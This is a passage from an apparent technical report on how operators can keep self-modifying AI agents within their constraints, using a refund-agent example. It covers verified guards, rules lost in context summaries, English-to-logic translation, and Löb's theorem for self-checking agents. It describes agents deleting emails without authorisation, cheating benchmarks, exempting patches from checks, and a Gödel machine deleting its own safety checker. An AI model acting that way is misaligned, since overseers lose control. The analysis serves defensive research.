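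The function can return a result in only two places. An answer from the model has just passed the check, and the fallback's answer of 0 satisfies the contract as long as the balance is not negative, which the verifier has to establish separately. Neither case depends on how the model produced its answer. Writing G for the guarded call, θ for the model's weights, Φ for the condition on inputs and Ψ for the contract on results, Banerjee and colleagues prove that

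for all θ and x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, G_θ(x)).

This holds for every θ, so neither retraining the model nor an agent's edits to its own weights can break the contract. The contract also holds if the shop switches to another model, provided the new one returns answers of the same type.

SEVerA builds an agent in four stages:

1. A planning model proposes guarded calls, each with its own contract, prompt and fallback. Dafny verifies each fallback.
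2. The planning model writes the agent's program, which may call a language model only through these guards.
3. Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the operator's specification, relying only on the guards' contracts. If it fails, the planning model receives the error and tries again.
4. If the weights are accessible, training adjusts them so that the agent completes more tasks and its answers pass the guards more often.

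The system then runs the agent on training tasks, uses the failures to guide the next attempt, and keeps the verified program with the best score. The planning model writes the contracts on individual calls, but it cannot use them to weaken the overall guarantee. For example, if the contract on choose_refund required only a positive number, Dafny could not prove that refunds stay within the balance, and the program would fail at the third stage.

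### Results on benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks, HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, give the agent a program and ask it to add the annotations Dafny needs to verify it. The agent must not change the program, because it could easily cheat by altering the code until it verifies. τ²-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with rules about things like who is eligible for a refund. GSM-Symbolic asks for a formula that solves a school maths problem.

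Each cell in the table gives the success rate, with the share of cases that broke a constraint in brackets. The last column shows how often the final answer came from the fallback.

| Benchmark | Best earlier method | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) | 7.9% |
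| τ²-bench, shop | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) | 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) | 21.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% (2.1%) | not reported | 66.0% (0%) | 2.1% |

The zeros follow from the proof, because the guards apply the same rules that the benchmark measures. The higher success rates are more surprising. Banerjee and colleagues attribute them to the constraints, which rule out shortcuts and make the planning model look for better programs. On HumanEvalDafny, much of the improvement also came from telling the model why its answer had failed. Without that feedback, success fell from 97.0% to 88.8%, only slightly above the earlier method.

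On τ²-bench, the agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that, without protection, broke the rules in 76.3% of shop conversations and 68.4% of airline conversations. The earlier method, a monitor called Agent-C, also prevented every violation. The airline test had only 38 tasks, so SEVerA's lead there is about five tasks.

The researchers retrained a language model on only one of these benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic. Its success rate rose from 53.2% to 66.0%, and no answer broke a constraint before or after retraining. The Dafny tasks used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers could not retrain because its weights are closed. They skipped training on τ²-bench because its long conversations made training too expensive.

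The guards added a moderate delay. On HumanEvalDafny, SEVerA took 18.2 seconds per program, compared with 9.8 seconds for the model alone.

### Wrong contracts, trusted code and useless answers

A proof does not correct a badly written contract, and the formal model can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues, who built Event-B Agent, asked another AI system to model a search for the smallest number in a list. Its model passed an automatic check but was correct only for lists whose smallest number was 3.

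SEVerA's guarantee also depends on code outside the proof. Banerjee and colleagues assume the contracts of all library functions are correct. If balance(order) returned yesterday's figure, the agent could overpay without contradicting the proof. They also assume these functions always finish and have no side effects. Sending a payment is a side effect, so the verified program could only choose the payment, and other trusted code would have to carry it out. SEVerA also translates the verified program from Dafny into Python before running it, so a mistake in the translator could break a constraint that Dafny had proved.

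An answer can also meet the contract and still be useless. The fallback in choose_refund never breaks a rule, but it pays nobody. On four of the five benchmarks, the fallbacks alone succeeded in at most 5.4% of cases. On DafnyBench they reached 29.3%, because some programs verified without any changes. If a bad edit to its weights stopped the refund agent from giving sensible answers, the guard would still enforce the limit, but by refusing every refund. A sudden rise in fallback use would be an early warning, but the shop would still need to test each new version, because a model can also give poor answers that pass the guard, such as offering $5 to a customer who is owed $300.

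A guard also works only if ordinary code can check each answer against the contract. For example, code can compare an amount with a balance, but it cannot test whether a refusal treats the customer fairly.

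## Prompts and constraints written in natural language

The refund agent's proposal to halve its prompt changes no code or permissions, so the checks in the last two sections don't apply to it. A checker would have to predict how a language model will respond to the shorter prompt. Constraints written in English cause a separate problem, because nobody can prove that a new version treats customers fairly until someone has decided what fairness requires. This is true even if the agent changes only its code.

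### Prompt edits and trace inclusion

A prompt affects an agent's actions only through the model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt q and the text u so far, the model assigns a score z to every possible next token and chooses token w with probability

p(w | q, u) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v).

The exponential function is always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole message is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Under any prompt, the model can therefore produce every message up to its length limit, and

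T(new prompt) = T(old prompt).

Trace inclusion thus holds for every prompt edit, even one that replaces the whole prompt with "refund everyone". It still holds when the comparison includes the rest of the agent, because the payment code allows the same tool calls whichever prompt the model received, and both versions can do whatever the code allows. Both versions therefore satisfy the approval constraint only if the code enforces it, however carefully the prompt is worded.

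In practice, many systems exclude very unlikely tokens or always choose the most likely one. If a system always chooses the most likely token, the same input should always produce the same reply. Changing one word of the prompt might turn "We have sent your refund" into "Your refund is on its way", which the old version would never have written to that customer. Inclusion then fails for nearly every edit, even harmless ones.

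An operator could try to ignore traces below some small probability, but any single ordinary reply is also improbable. If each of the 200 tokens in a reply had an 80% chance, the whole reply would have a probability of 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10²⁰. The operator would have to group replies by what they do, such as revealing another customer's order, and estimate each group's total probability with a statistical test rather than a proof.

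### What an added rule does

A sentence added to a prompt to forbid a behaviour shifts the model's probabilities but isn't guaranteed to make that behaviour less likely, whereas a ban added to a permissions file can only shrink the set of allowed requests.

Adding a written rule usually does help. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, studied real revisions of SKILL.md files, which contain instructions for coding agents. They sent 16 open models requests to which a newly added rule applied, once with the old file and once with the new one. On average, the new file raised the share of answers that followed the rule by 41 percentage points. Even so, when one revision told the agent to read a particular index file, only 43 of 80 answers named that file, up from 0 of 80. Most of the rules studied were instructions to use some command or file, and the selection process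 dropped bans and permission rules more often than other rules, so the result may not carry over to the shop's constraints.

Following one rule can also make it harder to follow another. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that followed all of them.

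| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Some decline is inevitable, because more rules give the model more chances to fail. But if 80 rules were equivalent to eight independent sets of ten, Claude Sonnet 5 would have kept them all in about 60% of essays (0.94⁸ ≈ 0.6). It never kept all 80, which suggests that the added rules made the others harder to keep. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) attributes part of this effect to tension and conflict between instructions, and offers a tool that scores how much a set of instructions conflicts. A refund agent that adds a rule after every mistake could therefore become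 less reliable at following the rules it already had.

A ban can make the forbidden output more likely. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave an open model with 7 billion parameters 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it was unlikely to choose the word anyway, and in 44% when it was very likely to. The ban raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of the cases where it failed and 13% of those where it worked. Most failures came from a ban that was too weak rather than one that backfired. Larger models may behave differently.

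Some instructions have no visible effect. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that adding a decision rule for poker to the prompt did not reliably make any of three models follow the rule more often. One model seemed to know the rule but misapply it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found that a conversational agent followed the rules in its prompt that a program could check by counting, such as limits on length, but not rules about manner, such as not being overly agreeable. One instruction made no difference at all. A constraint such as "Treat customers fairly" is closer to the rules about manner.

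Rules that agents write for themselves are even less reliable. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play text games and write rules from their own failures. Rules written by people raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the models could use good advice, but the rules the models wrote brought no reliable gain. Of the 32 model-written rules that the researchers examined, 7 were usable strategies based on what had happened, 9 were too general, and 16 were wrong, malformed or shortcuts. *Decision Context* (2026) reports that a rule retrieved for a case it does not fit can leave an agent worse off than having no memory at all.

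An agent's earlier decisions in a session can also weaken the effect of a rule that nobody has edited. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found that after an agent had decided one case correctly, it was more likely to break the rule on a similar case. For example, a refund agent that had just rightly approved one late return might wrongly approve the next because it looks similar.

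### Rules lost in summaries

Context compaction changes the text a model receives without producing a proposed modification that a gate could check. If a rule exists only in the conversation and the summary omits it, the model no longer receives it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but to take no action until told. The agent had a tool for deleting emails. Once its context passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it. The agent then received a scripted message to go on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30. Only 25 of the summaries kept the user's instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was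 missing.

Repeating the instruction immediately after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because a summary can distort the task as well as omit the rule. In one session, the summary had changed the task from "suggest deletions" to deleting promotional emails and spam.

The researchers built ConPACT to measure the loss more widely. It places 15 constraints in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The summaries kept 17% of the constraints on average. Labelling a constraint as important helped, but the best summariser among the open models still kept fewer than 40% of such constraints in the tool-using sessions. Shorter contexts helped more, with retention in those sessions reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens.

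The loss grows as agents summarise their own summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access, and no work derived from the original. Although each summary request explicitly asked the model to keep such constraints, the first summary lacked about one rule on average, and the tenth lacked about two. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.7 rules on average, while Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.5.

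Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the goal of its task from the files it has already written, but those files don't record that the user told it not to touch the payment system. The shop's constraints are mostly of the kinds that the summaries lost more often. Ordinary performance figures might not reveal the loss, since two of the models scored about the same on their tasks however early the summaries began.

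An agent that loses a rule and breaks it may not have broken it because of the loss. In the program-building tests, cheating began before the first summary, and an agent that is already cheating may have little reason to restate the rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that losing a rule causes violations. Seven models faced requests that a stated policy forbade, such as emailing a document outside the company. They never complied while the policy was in the context, but did so in 30% of cases after a summary. One model broke the policy 60% of the time when given summaries that omitted it, and never did once Chen put the policy back into those summaries. The same model also obeyed the policy in a long, unsummarised context, so length alone was not the cause.

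The effect of compaction also depends on the type of rule. In Chen's tests, violations of company-specific policies, such as spending limits, rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing someone's social security number. If a model loses the shop's $500 limit, its default behavior won't enforce that limit, because another shop might set it at $50 or $5,000.

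A faulty summary becomes a lasting modification if the agent saves it to memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging memories kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. For example, "a manager approved one $800 refund for this customer" could become "this customer's large refunds are approved".

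### Choices inside an exact-looking rule

Even if the model always received and followed every rule, someone would still have to decide what each rule means. The web-testing brief that David and colleagues turned into a contract looks exact but leaves open several questions besides the one about third-party subdomains.

| Instruction in the brief | Open question | Choice in the formal contract |
|---|---|---|
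| Test all subdomains of the client's site | May the agent follow a redirect to another domain? | Each request must have a permitted destination, so the monitor blocks the redirected request |
| Send at most 10,000 requests | Do several requests sent together count as one? | Every request that goes out counts |
| Send reports only to the operator's dashboard | Is a local log file a report? | The operator lists the permitted recipients for each kind of data |
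| None | At what times may the agent run its tests? | No rule about time |

Another reader could reasonably have chosen differently. In the example, a page on example.com redirects the agent to example-corp.com, which might belong to the same client. The client could be annoyed if the agent stopped there, or alarmed if it continued.

"Treat customers fairly" is much more ambiguous. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days, and 80% of requests from customers in cities meet the deadline, but only 60% of those from the countryside do, because parcels take longer. If the agent applies the deadline to everyone, it will approve a smaller share of requests from the countryside. To approve the same share from both groups, it would have to accept late parcels from the countryside that it would reject from a city. People defend both policies as fair, but the agent can't follow both.

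### Vague words, unforeseen cases and conflicts

Choosing between these policies would still leave borderline cases. A word is vague if it has clear cases on either side but no exact boundary between them. If the shop's rules require prompt replies, one within a minute is prompt and one after a month isn't, but no particular hour separates the two. A formal rule has to pick one. With a limit of 24 hours, a reply one minute late violates the rule, although no customer would care about the extra minute.

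Other rules seem precise until a case arises that their author never foresaw. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated it with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but a dictionary doesn't settle whether it covers toy cars or roller skates, which its author may never have considered.

The shop's approval constraint has the same weakness. When the owner wrote "human approval", every approval came from an employee who had read the request. Later, a manager might let an AI assistant approve routine refunds for her, or she might approve fifty at once without opening them. Whether these count as human approval depends on why the owner wanted the rule, and the phrase does not include that reason. Self-modification makes such questions more common, because each new tool or skill can bring the agent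 into situations that whoever wrote the rule had not considered.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the agent sends Anna's refund to another customer, and Anna asks where her money went. An honest and complete answer would reveal something about that customer, which the privacy constraint forbids. A formal checker can sometimes detect that two rules leave no permitted action. When the rules are in a prompt, the model responds anyway, and people might not notice that it had to choose between the rules.

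Models do not reliably make that choice as the operator would. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance collapsed in every model when a manager authorised an exception or the board had a policy of cutting costs. Several models also made little distinction between "must" and "should". An operator who writes "must" for the $500 limit and "should" for polite greetings may expect the limit to take priority, but the wording has little effect on those models. Some exceptions are legitimate, so the rule has to state who can grant them and how the agent can verify that person's identity.

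### Translating English into logic

One response is to have a language model translate the rule into a formal one, which a verifier can then check. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, built such a system. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the English request and a description of the agent. It writes a policy function that allows or denies actions, and a separate list of formal conditions that the function must satisfy.
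2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading itself.
3. A model writes test cases, and the system revises the function until it passes them.
4. A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies the formal conditions.

Once the agent is running, the function checks each action before it happens. A language model extracts the facts the function needs, such as an email's recipients, from the agent's inputs and outputs.

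Suppose the shop submits its approval constraint. The model could write this function and condition:

```
allow(amount, approved):
    return amount <= 500 or approved

ensures  allowed implies (amount <= 500 or approved)
```

The proof succeeds immediately. But both the function and the condition treat each payment as a separate refund, so the agent can still split $800 into two payments of $400. The same model wrote both, and the same misreading can appear in each. Write p for the policy function, φ for the formal condition and s for the English sentence. The verifier establishes that

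p satisfies φ,

while the shop needs to know that p satisfies s. This would follow if φ implied s, but s is not a formula, so no verifier can check that step. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only meaningful if the user confirms that the formal conditions match their intent.

Their published results measure how well the whole system works, not how often the translation is right. On a test with four kinds of attack, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero for each of four models. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged each action, also reduced it to zero, but the agents completed fewer tasks. With VeriGuard, the attack success rate had already reached zero before the formal verification step, so this test could not show any benefit from the proof.

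Two other tests measured whether the system correctly allowed or denied access. It made no mistakes on questions about hospital records. On web tasks with safety rules, 2.8% to 4.9% of its decisions were wrong, depending on the model. It missed at most 1% of the forbidden actions, so most of the errors were unnecessary refusals. These figures combine mistakes in translating the rule with mistakes in extracting facts while the agent runs. The rules in both tests were fairly explicit, and the system would probably make more mistakes with a rule about fairness.

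Amazon's AgentCore can likewise draft Cedar rules from an English description. Its automated checks look for logical errors in the Cedar rule but don't test whether the rule matches the English. AWS does not appear to have published an error rate for the translation. Its documentation contains the mismatch described earlier, where the English allows refunds of "$500 or less" but the Cedar rule allows only refunds under $500. Both rules are consistent and sensible, so a logical check of the Cedar version would find nothing wrong.

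The shop could catch some of these errors by asking for two independent translations and using the policy comparison described earlier to search for a request on which they differ. If one permits a refund of exactly $500 and the other denies it, an employee can say which is right without reading any logic. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translations are correct, because both may treat each payment as a separate refund. Showing staff a few realistic sequences, including one with two payments on the same order, would also help.

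### Checking the text itself

A program can check some facts about a written rule without interpreting it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each rule file and comparing it each time the harness loads the file. This takes little compute and detects any change to the file. It would reject the refund agent's shorter prompt, because the instruction never to mention another customer's order would no longer appear word for word.

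However, moving a rule can change how well a model follows it, even if the wording stays the same. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, adherence rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points for two models and fell by about 2 to 9 points for two others. The agent could also leave the rule intact and add a sentence elsewhere that exempts loyal customers. The operator can prevent changes in position by fixing where the rules appear as well as their wording, but someone has to review the rest of the prompt to catch an added exemption.

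Rules that must survive compaction should stay outside the text that the agent summarises. Wang and colleagues built a tool that works alongside the summariser. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraints to a separate list, which the tool attaches to every summary. In the ConPACT tests, the tool kept 90–95% of the constraints, depending on the type of session. When the researchers asked a model to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant action, the share of compliant choices rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

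The small model is needed to recognise constraints that users can state anywhere in a conversation. The shop's five constraints are known in advance, so ordinary code can insert them after each summary. If the agent rephrases them to save space, the check becomes harder. A program can verify that an order number or a dollar limit is still there, but as Shah and Kathrotia note, deciding whether a paraphrase preserves a rule takes another model, which can also make mistakes.

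### A formal rule for the clear cases

The operator can also avoid having to define an English rule exactly. Let B be the set of traces that everyone would agree violate it, and F the set of traces that a formal rule permits. The formal rule is safe for the clear cases if

F ∩ B = ∅.

For the approval constraint, B could contain every trace with a single payment over $500 and no record of a person's approval. The shop might then choose a stricter formal rule that limits the total value of everything the agent gives a customer for one order to $400, unless a named employee approves. A solver can prove that this rule permits nothing in B. The rule also covers instalments and gift cards, so the shop doesn't have to decide whether those are refunds. However, a person must now review a $450 refund, which the English rule plainly allows the agent to pay by itself.

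Fairness also has a clear part, since nearly everyone would agree that a customer's name should not affect the refund decision. The shop could remove the name before the model decides, and let other code add it to the reply. The model then cannot use the name, although it might still guess something about the customer from their address or writing style. Removing the name meets only this one requirement of fairness.

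B also has to be a formal description, and someone has to judge whether it includes the clear violations. B is easier to define than the whole rule because the operator can leave out the doubtful cases. An incomplete B limits what the proof covers, but it doesn't make the formal rule less strict.

### What holds each rule in place

Before accepting a modification, the operator can ask what would happen if the model ignored a given rule. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. They found 5,017 constraints on these calls and sorted them into three levels:

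- Prompt-only: the program asks the model to comply and never checks. This applied to 22% of the constraints.
- Code-checked: the program tests the result, and rejects or repairs one that breaks the rule. This applied to 70.5%.
- Capability-bound: the agent lacks the means to break the rule, for example because it has no tool for deleting records. This applied to 7.6%.

Among the constraints on the request, which includes the prompt, 67% were prompt-only. Many of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, would be hard to check in code. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints concerned form, which code could have checked. For instance, one financial agent's prompt called for at most eight indicators from a fixed list, but its code checked only that the reply contained a tool call.

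A check can be present but inadequate. The researchers used AI agents, with human reviewers, to work out what each call ought to guarantee without looking at its code. Although 82% of the places had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met all of these expectations. In one research tool, a model is asked whether a topic is acceptable and should answer "Yes." or "No." The program rejects the topic only if the answer begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval. A safety check in Google's Gemini CLI allowed an action if the model's verdict was empty or unreadable. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections into checks on coding agents, avoids this mistake by recording "unknown" when there is too little evidence and not counting that result as compliance.

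Moving a rule out of the prompt can make it much more effective. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites results for ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in coding agents' instruction files into outside checks. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. Weng and colleagues found 38 weaknesses that they could trigger in running agents, and a small code change stopped the original exploit in every case. Attempts to fix three of these weaknesses by labelling untrusted text in the prompt had mixed results.

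For a self-modifying agent, the three levels suggest a check that doesn't require interpreting the rules' wording. The shop lists each rule with the code or permission that enforces it. The gate then rejects any modification that moves a rule to a lower level, from permissions to code or from code to the prompt. For example, the agent might delete the approval check from its refund routine and add a firm paragraph about approvals to its prompt. The prompt would describe the rule in more detail, but nothing would enforce it.

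Such a list would also reveal rules that never had any enforcement. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. The refund agent's list might look like this:

| Constraint | Part that code or permissions can enforce | Part that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above $500 | The payment tool requires an approval record for the order and amount | Whether the person who approved it understood the request |
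| Privacy | The agent can open only the current customer's records | Whether it repeats something about other people from that customer's messages |
| Stop requests | A stop button blocks all further payments | Whether "please hold off for now" in a message is a stop request |
| Refunds to the right person | Money goes only to the card that paid for the order | Whether the agent found the right order |
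| Fairness | The model doesn't receive the customer's name | Tone, leniency and the quality of explanations |

Tests and human review have to cover the last column. To check fairness, the staff who label the test conversations need to agree with each other. If two trained reviewers disagree about one conversation in ten, the shop can't use their labels to show that fewer than one in a hundred is unfair, however many conversations they read.

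Those disagreements are still useful, because they show where the rule is unclear. The owner can decide the disputed cases and add the decisions to the written rule. The agent should not make these decisions about its own constraints. For example, if it recorded that automatic approval counts as human approval, it would change the constraint's meaning without changing the original wording.

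## Whether the checker survives the modifications it checks

An agent can get past any check of its constraints by reinterpreting them or by editing the program that does the checking. Suppose the refund agent, after several rejected patches, proposes that patches shorter than ten lines no longer need a proof. The gate may well accept this change, because it leaves the payment code alone and every refund still follows the rules. But the agent's next short patch could then break the approval constraint without being checked. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that such an agent has no fixed part to rely on, since even its verification code can change.

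### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for such an agent gives the checker no special protection. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designer knows about the environment. The designer also supplies a utility function, a formula that scores how well things turn out, such as the total reward over the machine's lifetime. The proof searcher works through possible proofs until it finds one showing that

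U(switch to the new code now) > U(keep running the old code),

where U is expected utility. The machine then switches.

The right-hand side already includes the value of waiting for a better rewrite, because the old code would have gone on looking for others. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The new code need not contain a proof searcher, and the checker survives only while it helps to raise U. In *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's past and future, Schmidhuber explicitly includes rewrites that destroy the searcher. If the shop planned to shut the refund agent down tomorrow, for example, the agent might prove that it would do better to delete the searcher and spend the computing time on refunds.

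The shop's constraints survive under the same conditions. Suppose the shop awards one point per refund handled. Code that skips the approval step is faster, so the machine could correctly prove that deleting the step raises utility. Violations can still raise utility if the shop penalizes them. If each unapproved refund over $500 loses 50 points, a rewrite that handles 200 more refunds and causes two violations still gains 100 points. Even assigning zero utility to every run that contains a violation doesn't guarantee that the constraint survives. If a rewrite earns 5% more in runs without violations but has a 1% chance of causing one, expected utility rises by a factor of 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and the machine adopts the rewrite.

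Axioms can preserve a constraint too, but only if they describe a real obstacle, such as a payment terminal that blocks large refunds without a manager's key. Every rewrite then complies with the rule because the terminal enforces it. If the shop later replaces the terminal and nobody updates the axioms, the machine's proofs will still be valid but will describe equipment the shop no longer uses.

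The designer could rule out such trade-offs by also requiring a proof that the new code will always keep the approval constraint. The proof would have to cover every later version the new code turns itself into, so the agent would have to reason about which proofs its successors will accept. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) that practical systems have replaced proofs with statistical tests. For an agent that does require proof, a theorem of logic is an obstacle.

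### Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent's properties "tile" if they repeat from one version to the next. In the simplest case, an agent acts only if it can prove in some formal theory T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

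If the agent could list everything its successor will do, it could prove each action safe in advance. But a better successor is useful because it will find actions that the agent has not thought of. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, restate a requirement from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle: the agent must be able to trust its successor for general reasons, without predicting its choices. The obvious general reason is that whatever the successor proves is true. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and T ⊢ φ when T does prove it. For every statement φ of the form "action a is safe", the agent needs

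T ⊢ □φ → φ.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to any such theory that includes basic arithmetic:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

So T can establish "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements that it proves anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
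2. Add ¬φ ("φ is false") to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory then proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So ¬φ contradicts T, and T proves φ.

Let φ be "it is safe to send the shop's whole bank balance to a stranger". If T proved the trust rule for every action, including this one, then by Löb's theorem it would prove φ. The same argument applies to every other action, so the agent would regard them all as safe. If the rule covered all statements, not only those about safety, T would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent agent therefore cannot adopt the general rule within its own theory. It can trust its successor's proofs only where it already has proofs of its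 own, which defeats the purpose of building a better successor.

A successor that uses T may still be safe and reliable, and someone with a stronger theory may be able to prove that it is.

### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can trust a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the rule that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same rule for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉. Löb's theorem allows this because no theory has to assert its own soundness. But each change lowers the level by one, so an agent that starts at T₁₀₀ reaches T₀ after a hundred changes and can approve no more successors this way. Hope, the Ouroboros deployment that changed itself 1,085 times, would have had to start at level 1,085 or higher.

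Some schemes that let the chain continue forever fall into what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to cancel a queued payment at some point. Each version proves that a later version will cancel it and so doesn't cancel it itself, which means the payment is never cancelled.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used the proof assistant HOL4 to derive a trust rule for higher-order logic, which engineers use to verify real software. Under this rule, any statement provable in ordinary higher-order logic is true. The derivation assumes that a certain extremely large infinite set exists, so the theory used to derive the rule is again stronger than the theory the rule covers. They extended the method to programs that replace themselves by adding an endless series of such assumptions. The rule is usable in a proof assistant, but someone has to accept the extra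 assumptions without proof.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more, so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it at limited risk. It comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of at least about 90%. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because a high probability is not a proof. However, the guarantee holds only in the long run, so a gate that has to decide about a patch today could not rely on it. Demski and colleagues note that the system's early beliefs can be almost anything.

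Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They consider an agent that could force itself, by a modification now, to respond to some later situation with action a. It could also leave itself unmodified and choose freely when the situation arises. They assume that the world rewards only outward behaviour, so a robot that rewires itself does no better than one that merely pretends to and then behaves the same way. It follows that

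value(modify) = value(don't modify, and later do a) ≤ value(don't modify, and later do whatever is best).

If the agent expects its later self to choose well, it never strictly prefers the modification. The proof requires no prediction of the later choice, so it respects the Vingean principle, but it depends on strong assumptions:

- Each modification changes the response to exactly one situation and cannot trigger further modifications. The refund agent's shorter prompt, which affects every conversation, falls outside the theorem.
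- The world must not reward an agent for how it works inside. A payment company that charged lower fees to agents containing its own software would break this assumption.
- The agent must estimate the value of its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

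*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last of these. If the agent's estimate can be off by up to ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than making no change. For the agent to become stable, this error must shrink towards zero for all possible modifications at once as the agent learns.

These theorems describe an agent's motives, so they would apply equally to an agent whose aim was to pay out as much money as possible. They show that such an agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions, but they don't show that its decisions respect the shop's rules. They also don't establish what the agent does when a modification looks exactly as good as no modification. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that tiling theorems need much more development before they can yield much practical advice.

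### One checker for every version

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent that has to certify its own standard of proof. The operator can avoid this obstacle by keeping one checker, K, that no version of the agent can alter or replace. Suppose that every new version has to pass K, and that K accepts a version only with a valid proof that T(new) ⊆ P. If K's axioms are true and its code is correct, every accepted version satisfies P. The agent does not have to prove that K is reliable. The operator trusts K for other reasons, perhaps because it is short and many experts have examined it.

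The drawback is that K never improves, but the agent can still get better at finding proofs, which is usually much harder than checking them. The refund agent could train itself for months to write better proofs while K stayed the same few thousand lines of code. However, K's axioms, the facts it accepts without proof, also stay fixed. If they describe payments but not gift cards, K can never certify a patch whose safety depends on how gift cards work. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about programs would have no proof even if the axioms described the shop perfectly, although this is unlikely to affect a rule about a $500 limit.

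Freezing K also preserves any mistakes in it. A bug that lets K accept a false proof might never matter to a person who writes a few proofs a year, but an agent that generates thousands of attempts and keeps whatever K accepts is much more likely to find it.

The agent can safely make the checker faster. It proposes a new checker K′ and proves, to K's satisfaction, that K could prove everything K′ accepts:

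accepted by K′ ⊆ provable in K.

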